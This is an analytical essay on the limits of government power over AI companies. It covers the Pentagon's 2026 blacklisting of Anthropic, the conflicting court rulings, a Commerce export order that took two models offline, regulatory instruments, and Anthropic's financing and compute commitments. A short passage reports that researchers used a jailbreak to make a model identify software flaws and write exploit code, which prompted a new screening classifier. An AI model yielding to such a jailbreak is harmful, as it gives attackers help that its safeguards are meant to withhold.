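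In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone. He said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", depending on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. Rao was asking a court for urgent relief, so he had good reason to emphasize the danger. Still, the gap between his two estimates is plausible, because the larger one included private companies that might drop Claude to protect their government contracts.

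The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 that invoked a 2010 procurement law. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains, this law lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from sensitive information systems used for national security. It doesn't let him control other agencies' purchases or make contractors cut all ties with the supplier. The Pentagon also made a second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief. Different courts heard the challenges to the two designations, which is partly why the rulings conflict.

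### Where the government's business went

Many agencies complied within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services moved to drop it, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and forbade other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline for the removal.

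Other AI companies were ready to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. The Pentagon had an interest in making the change look easy, and the figure doesn't show how well the replacements performed. But if it is roughly right, the Pentagon took about four months to replace most of what it had bought from Anthropic. No Cold War military service could have replaced a bomber or a missile submarine that quickly, because usually only one company knew how to make it.

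The government kept some ties with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei on the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and began giving some government partners access. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, although the president had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

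### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said its ban still stood. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington, which was considering the second designation, declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

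On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had originally warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

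When the government acts as a customer, for instance by ending a contract, it has some latitude over what its contractors say. Lin wrote that here it had exercised "sovereign power, not contractual power". She accepted that it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that her ruling left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

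On September 25, the appeals court upheld the second designation two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its information systems created the kind of risk the 2018 law covers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

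The two courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law, since Lin thought the fear of sabotage was a pretext and the appeals judges took it seriously. Both orders can still be in effect at the same time. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but it may not forbid those contractors to use Claude for unrelated business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

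Neither ruling limits the government's basic freedom to stop buying, whatever the full court does. The legal dispute was over the additional penalties. Similarly, a Cold War contractor could dispute its settlement but could not make the government take the weapon. But the freedom to stop buying gives the government less leverage over a company when it is only a minor customer.

### Revenue after the government left

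Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. It rose to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after Trump's order. If government agencies had still supplied 1 percent of sales, they would have spent $116 million in the second quarter. Revenue grew by about 60 times that amount, $6.9 billion, from the first quarter to the second.

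Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue at $16.8 billion, up about 45 percent from the previous quarter, when it had more than doubled. He attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Forlini adds that OpenAI's price cuts had attracted software engineers. Commercial rivals seem to have hurt Anthropic more than the Pentagon did.

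Rao's two estimates can be compared with the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. If the Defense Department work was worth $900 million, the most that "hundreds of millions" could reasonably mean, it would equal less than 3 percent of that total. A loss of $3 billion across the whole business would equal about 9 percent. Either loss would have been painful, but neither would have threatened the survival of a company growing this fast. Investors apparently agreed. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was heading for a public offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, but asked whether that price fully reflected the government's hostility.

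The pressure also failed to change the company's position. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would move it on the two uses, and it has kept both restrictions. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it depended little on government revenue, but OpenAI, which also earned most of its money elsewhere, reached terms with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic said that dropping the restrictions would erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. A company without that conviction might have given way to keep even a small customer.

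### Why the case is weak evidence about limits on AI

The revenue figures don't measure the full effect of the government's actions. Demand for AI was growing so fast in early 2026 that Anthropic could have lost several large customers without a visible dip in revenue. Calculating what the blacklist cost would require knowing how much Anthropic would have earned without it. Lin's injunction also suspended the most threatening measures after 27 days, before most companies had time to replace Claude. In June, Commerce Department export restrictions led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two newest models for all customers, which makes the boycott's effect even harder to isolate.

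The government's actions did some real commercial damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about them, according to Lin's ruling. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Months later, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its draft prospectus also listed possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies include even unlikely risks in a prospectus because they can be sued for leaving one out, so these warnings show that losses were possible, not that they were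 likely.

The boycott also affected only one seller. The Pentagon moved its work from Anthropic to Anthropic's competitors, so the AI industry lost no customer. The dispute was a business opportunity for those rivals, so they had little financial reason to defend Anthropic, although some of their employees supported it in court. Similarly, when Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, Rockwell lost the work and Boeing gained a missile program. An agreement to limit AI, however, would apply to all the leading companies at once, so they would probably be much less divided.

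By a rough estimate, AI companies could have replaced the revenue lost to a government boycott of the whole industry with a few weeks of commercial growth. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for up to $200 million each. Together these were worth at most $800 million, about 7 percent of what Anthropic alone earned in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate of a few weeks also allows for purchases by civilian agencies, secret programs and contractors, which would raise the total, perhaps by several times.

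The case is also an awkward precedent because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept fewer restrictions on the use of its models, whereas an arms control agreement would impose more. The dispute shows how one company reacted when its largest potential military customer tried to overrule its safety terms. It provides no direct evidence of how Anthropic, or a company with fewer scruples, would react to a legal cap on training new models.

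Regardless of these uncertainties, a government could not prevent the development of models like Claude by refusing to buy them. During the Cold War, when the US government declined to buy the B-1, production stopped because the government was paying for it. When the government declined to buy Claude, Anthropic kept training new versions with money from investors and other customers, and released more capable models within months.

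## What a government can do besides not buying

A government that is only a minor customer of AI companies has to restrict them by rule, so it must find a law that authorizes the rule and defend the rule if anyone challenges it.

Political deadlock therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of company. Rockwell could in principle lose the B-1 if the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree, because a weapon needed new money every year, whereas an AI company loses nothing if they fail to agree on a new restriction. The president can act without Congress only where an existing law gives him enough power. In June 2026 the Trump administration decided that export law gave him that power.

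### How two models went offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

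The order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but its older models stayed available.

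Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

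Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The public evidence favors Anthropic on this point, although much of it comes from the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment (S&P Global, 2026), but the government has not published one.

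Amazon's part in the affair shows that the industry does not always act together. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. But it also develops its own models and sells those of Anthropic's rivals. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but some analysts thought it had little to lose from a setback to the leading company.

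Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the signers as calling models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. They argued that the jailbreak had only made Fable 5 review code for security flaws, which defenders do every day. If the government punished companies for this ability, they might remove it, while attackers kept using Chinese models that had it.

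Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off their access to AI models overnight. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes alarm among many European politicians, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

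### Why the restrictions ended

Lutnick relented in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

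Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for its tests. Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which change had persuaded officials.

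If weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier removed little danger, and something else probably contributed to the reversal. Rozenshtein had observed in the first days that a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry, so the government also had a reason to settle. Protests by users and allies may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

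Anthropic did not give in to the February boycott, but it changed a product within 18 days in response to the June letter. This was partly because the letter's demands were easier to accept. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, whereas the Pentagon's terms conflicted with its principles. The letter also threatened far more revenue than the boycott, because it kept the company from selling its newest model to anyone.

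### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal authority | Speed | How a company can resist | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | A 2018 statute, though its use on remote access is in doubt | Hours | Negotiate, or sue on narrow grounds | Foreign users of American models |
| Approval before release | Voluntary now; a compulsory system would need Congress | Up to 30 days per model | Refuse to take part and risk an export order | Little, except over companies that depend on the US |
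| Control of chip supply | The same 2018 statute for exports; probably a new law for domestic limits | Immediate for new sales, slow for chips already installed | Lobby, or redesign the chip | Many chips made abroad with American technology |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 statute that Congress has to renew | Days to weeks | Reject the order or sue | Little |
| Outright ban | A new act of Congress | Months or years to pass | Lobby, then challenge it in court | Needs foreign cooperation |

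### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology to foreigners. The department normally publishes a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and in private. Kessler said other departments do not necessarily review such a letter, as they do a license decision.

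Officials had regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the method familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in specified countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

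The order's main legal weakness is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Export law covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

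The government could reply that access gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this possibility is enough, because existing rules do not treat potential access as a release. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build a cyberweapon. That is a much better reason to restrict particular answers than to ban all foreign use.

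No court has ruled on these questions. The 2018 statute, available on GovInfo, exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion LegalTech, reports that the American software company, which has developers in Canada, brought such a case on June 23 but dropped it once access returned. Anthropic did not sue. A company that loses sales every day has good reason to negotiate first, and if it settles, no court rules on the government's claim.

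Export controls also have a gap that the shutdown concealed. The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving American citizens, so if AI companies learn to verify nationality, they could obey a similar order and keep their American customers. It also did not stop Anthropic from training another model, although the company would have had to keep many of its foreign researchers away from the two models it had just released. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that American export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. Anthropic's own tests partly support this, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

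### Approval before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review, but Trump rejected it because he feared losing America's lead. By its own terms, the signed order does not authorize mandatory licensing. A president would need a statute to make approval compulsory.

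The request became harder to refuse after June 12. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 another developer, evidently OpenAI, released its newest models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had gone through government reviews that it said were not sustainable.

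The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The system is hard to challenge in court because a company that cooperates has received no order. It is also fragile, because a company that refused could make the government defend its export powers before a judge. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy through private letters rather than rules that treat everyone alike. War on the Rocks has published a proposal for a permanent review agency with powers set by statute, which is close to what Anthropic says it wants.

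Review before release has two further limits. First, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after publication, so only a review beforehand could keep it from the public. Second, a company can train a model and use it internally without passing a review, so approval for public sale comes too late if the danger comes from what the company does with its own models.

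### Control of chip supply

A government can limit the training of AI models itself by controlling chips. Chips are physical, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a large model takes many thousands of them. The export statute already covers them. In August 2022, the Commerce Department told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and public rules for the whole industry followed in October. These rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they reach much further abroad than most domestic laws.

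Besides lobbying, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits and sold them in China until the government tightened the rules a year later. A treaty that capped computing power would invite the same response unless officials could revise its limits quickly. Enforcement is also expensive. The export control bureau asked Congress in 2026 to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

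So far, the United States has used this instrument against foreign buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits on chip exports country by country, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Export rules don't restrict how many chips an American company installs in Texas. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to limit that, and the company would still have the chips it already owned. An agreement between the United States and China could nevertheless cover most of the world's supply. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Nolan, estimates that the two countries control about 90 percent of AI computing infrastructure.

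### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, mainly to make companies produce what the armed forces needed. Under the act, the government can require a company to accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. Officials can use the act without a new vote in Congress, and companies usually have days or weeks to accept or reject an order. Hegseth's February threat against Anthropic relied on this power.

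Anthropic would have had a reasonable defense. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were such terms. Courts have also stopped presidents who compelled companies without clear authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike, even in wartime.

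The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to imposing limits because its purpose is to increase production, but two of its provisions might help. One lets the president collect information. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report very large training runs to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The other lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, which might conceivably include data centers. To control a civilian market this way, he would have to find that the material was scarce, critical and essential to national defense. A president who wanted companies to train fewer large models would have difficulty justifying that goal under this test. He also could not use the act to command a foreign laboratory that did no business in the United States.

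### An outright ban

Congress has the clearest authority to limit AI, because it can regulate commerce and make violations a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

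Such a statute would fill most of the gaps in the other instruments. It could apply to training as well as release, treat all companies alike, and last until Congress repealed it. But it is the slowest to adopt and gives opponents the most chances to stop it, in committees, in both chambers and at the president's desk. After it passed, companies could argue in court that terms like "precursor" were too vague for a criminal law, or that the ban restricted speech. A precise cap on computing power would be easier to defend against the claim of vagueness.

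Companies would probably have a weak claim to compensation if the government banned their product. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol even though it destroyed most of the value of Mugler's brewery. Unlike a contractor whose weapon the government cancels, a company that loses a product to a general ban usually recovers nothing. A ban therefore costs the Treasury little, but companies have more reason to fight it because they have more to lose.

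An American law could bind American companies and anyone who trained models in the United States, but it could not by itself stop a lab in China. It might also encourage some developers to move abroad. Export controls on chips and weights would make moving harder, so a lasting ban would probably need them too.

### Who pays for a restriction

When Carter ended production of the B-1, Rockwell and its workers bore most of the loss, since no hospital or software company used the bomber. The June restrictions disrupted thousands of organizations that had no part in the dispute. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The wording comes from a lawsuit, but it is plausible for a small company that had built its product on Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every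 internal tool and automated process that might send requests to the two models, and to check which foreign employees could use them.

Whether such customers join the opposition to a limit depends on what it takes away. In June they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor. If a government withdrew all the comparable models at once, the protests would probably be far louder. Under a cap on future training runs, customers would keep what they already had but miss the improvements they expected, while developers and their investors would take the immediate loss. The June protests are therefore a better guide to how customers would react to a recall of existing products than to a limit on new ones.

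The chipmaker is the first to lose money from chip controls. After the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell there. Restrictions on foreigners also hurt the government that imposes them, but later, by giving allies a reason to develop alternatives. The European Commission had already proposed to triple the European Union's data center capacity within five to seven years, and the shutdown strengthened the case for it. If allies do develop alternatives, the next American order will affect fewer people.

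### China's control over its own companies

An agreement to limit AI would require China to restrain its companies as well, and the Chinese government has strong tools for doing so. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. Regulators can also act with little warning. In November 2020, they halted a stock offering of about $34 billion by the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

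On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It therefore leaves out the activity that Lutnick's letter had stopped. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

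These rules regulate what leaves the country, not how powerful a model a company may train at home. China could probably impose a domestic cap faster than the United States, since its companies have few ways to fight the government in court. But its leaders want a strong AI industry, and other countries would struggle to check whether China enforced a cap in secret.

### What remains of the first lesson

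The first lesson relies on the government controlling an industry's income, but it doesn't control the income of AI companies. The lesson's conclusion still partly holds, for a different reason. The US government took Anthropic's best model away from every customer in the world with one letter. That power is legal rather than financial, and it works faster than any Cold War budget decision did.

Government restrictions are less suited to limiting AI companies for long. When the government stopped paying for a bomber, the factory stayed closed for lack of money, and officials had nothing more to do. When it restricts an AI company, officials have to enforce and defend the rule for as long as they want it to last, while the company keeps earning money from other products and can spend it on the next model. The June order lasted 18 days, relied on a disputed reading of the law and barely affected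 training. A lasting limit on training would almost certainly require a new law, and AI companies that oppose one will have their best chance of stopping it in Congress, where they only need to keep the bill from passing.

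## Investors, debt and long-term computing contracts

How hard AI companies and their backers fight such a law will depend partly on what they would lose. The third and fourth lessons from the Cold War are that companies resist more when more money is already committed, and less when they have other work. Both lessons come from the defense industry, which had less of its own capital at stake than its size suggests.

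### Whose capital built the bombers

A contractor building a bomber worked largely with the government's money, because progress payments covered most of its costs before delivery and the government often owned the plant. The rest of the money came mainly from American shareholders and banks, partly because security rules discouraged foreign owners.

A company needs a facility clearance to handle classified information, and the Pentagon can refuse or suspend it if a foreign owner might gain access to secrets or influence the work. Under the current rules, a contractor has to report any foreigner who holds 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. For a small stake, the board may only have to promise formally to keep the investor away from classified work. But a foreign parent company may have to hand its votes to government-approved Americans, or accept cleared American directors on the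 subsidiary's board, as Britain's BAE Systems did.

In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a company controlled by the French state, tried to buy the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt American contractor. It withdrew after the Pentagon objected to its plans for protecting secrets. Congress then barred companies controlled by foreign governments from contracts involving the most sensitive information, unless officials granted a waiver.

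These rules restrict foreign control, not all foreign money, and they apply to AI companies that want classified work. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional funding round in 2021, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The Pentagon later cleared the company to handle Top Secret material. AI companies have more foreign investors than defense contractors do, mainly because they need much more capital and most of their business requires no clearance.

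The US government could also restrict foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, including some minority stakes in companies with critical technology. But blocking a foreign investor would do little to limit AI as long as American investors were willing to replace it.

### Who has money in AI companies

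Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In November, it received about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing, before fees, and $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Adding these sums to the June balance gives about $249 billion.

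Anthropic had spent surprisingly little of its investors' money by the summer. Its main exposure comes from commitments to pay for compute over many years. The companies it has promised to pay are building the data centers and filling them with chips.

Some of Anthropic's capital comes from foreign governments. KSL reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was one of two investors that led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC also says it was among the leaders of another round, which included the Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. No Cold War contractor had foreign states among its major shareholders. These governments might press Washington not to impose a limit that would reduce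 the value of their holdings, although nobody has documented such pressure so far.

Ordinary savers became Anthropic shareholders on November 19, 2026. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Many more people will own a small part of the company through index funds.

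The public's direct stake is still small. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares sold in the offering made up only about 6 percent of that. Founders, employees, earlier investors and suppliers own nearly all the rest, so they would bear most of the loss if a limit reduced the share price.

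Public shareholders also can't force the company to fight a limit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which would make it harder to raise more money, but with $249 billion Anthropic has little need to do so soon.

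### Suppliers that are also investors and resellers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity, and sell its models through their cloud marketplaces. Those marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). If a limit hurt Anthropic, Google could therefore lose investment gains, computing revenue and sales of a popular product.

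Anthropic's suppliers have invested sums that are large even for companies of their size. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google and Microsoft took part in the November private sale, along with the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC. Their new shares generally carry no vote, so any influence the suppliers have over Anthropic comes from contracts and the promise of further money.

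Two of the investments promised to Anthropic depend on its continued growth. Google has promised up to $20 billion more but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A cap on total compute could stop Amazon's payments, and any limit that held down revenue could delay part of Google's. Either way, Anthropic would lose access to the money when it was most likely to need it.

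Broadcom lends Anthropic money to pay the rent on equipment that Broadcom leases to it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the loans can reach $42 billion, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. The Pentagon also financed its contractors, but as the customer it could stop the work and accept the loss. Broadcom is a supplier and is repaid only if Anthropic keeps earning money.

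### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to a November 10 filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Lower figures still circulate because the first version of the prospectus left the total blank. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026), for example, quotes the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who put the commitments at $637 billion.

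Much of this spending is very hard to escape. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The contracts run until 2033 or, in Amazon's case, 2036. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Anthropic has no equivalent of the Pentagon's right to terminate a contract for convenience.

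A new law capping AI training would not necessarily release Anthropic from its computing contracts. American contract law can excuse a party whose performance has become illegal, but a cap on training would not make it illegal to rent chips. Unless the contracts have a clause about changes in the law, Anthropic would have to argue that the cap had destroyed the contracts' purpose, which courts rarely accept.

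The agreement with SpaceX is the main exception. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, but according to Zinner, only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore end the whole agreement by about the end of June 2027. By then it would have paid roughly $30 billion, so it would avoid paying up to $90 billion. SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips. A cancellation could also worry SpaceX's lenders, since it has arranged $40 billion of financing for AI chips with the investment firm Apollo, according to a headline on KSL.

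As of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than $80 for every dollar of those contracts. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This need for rapid growth is the mechanism behind the third lesson.

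### If a limit stopped revenue from growing

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, and $900.9 billion would equal about 13 years of revenue.

That ratio is alarming but not very informative, because the payments continue until 2045 and their timing matters more. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Suppose a limit freezes Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the 2030 figure includes the first year's payments.

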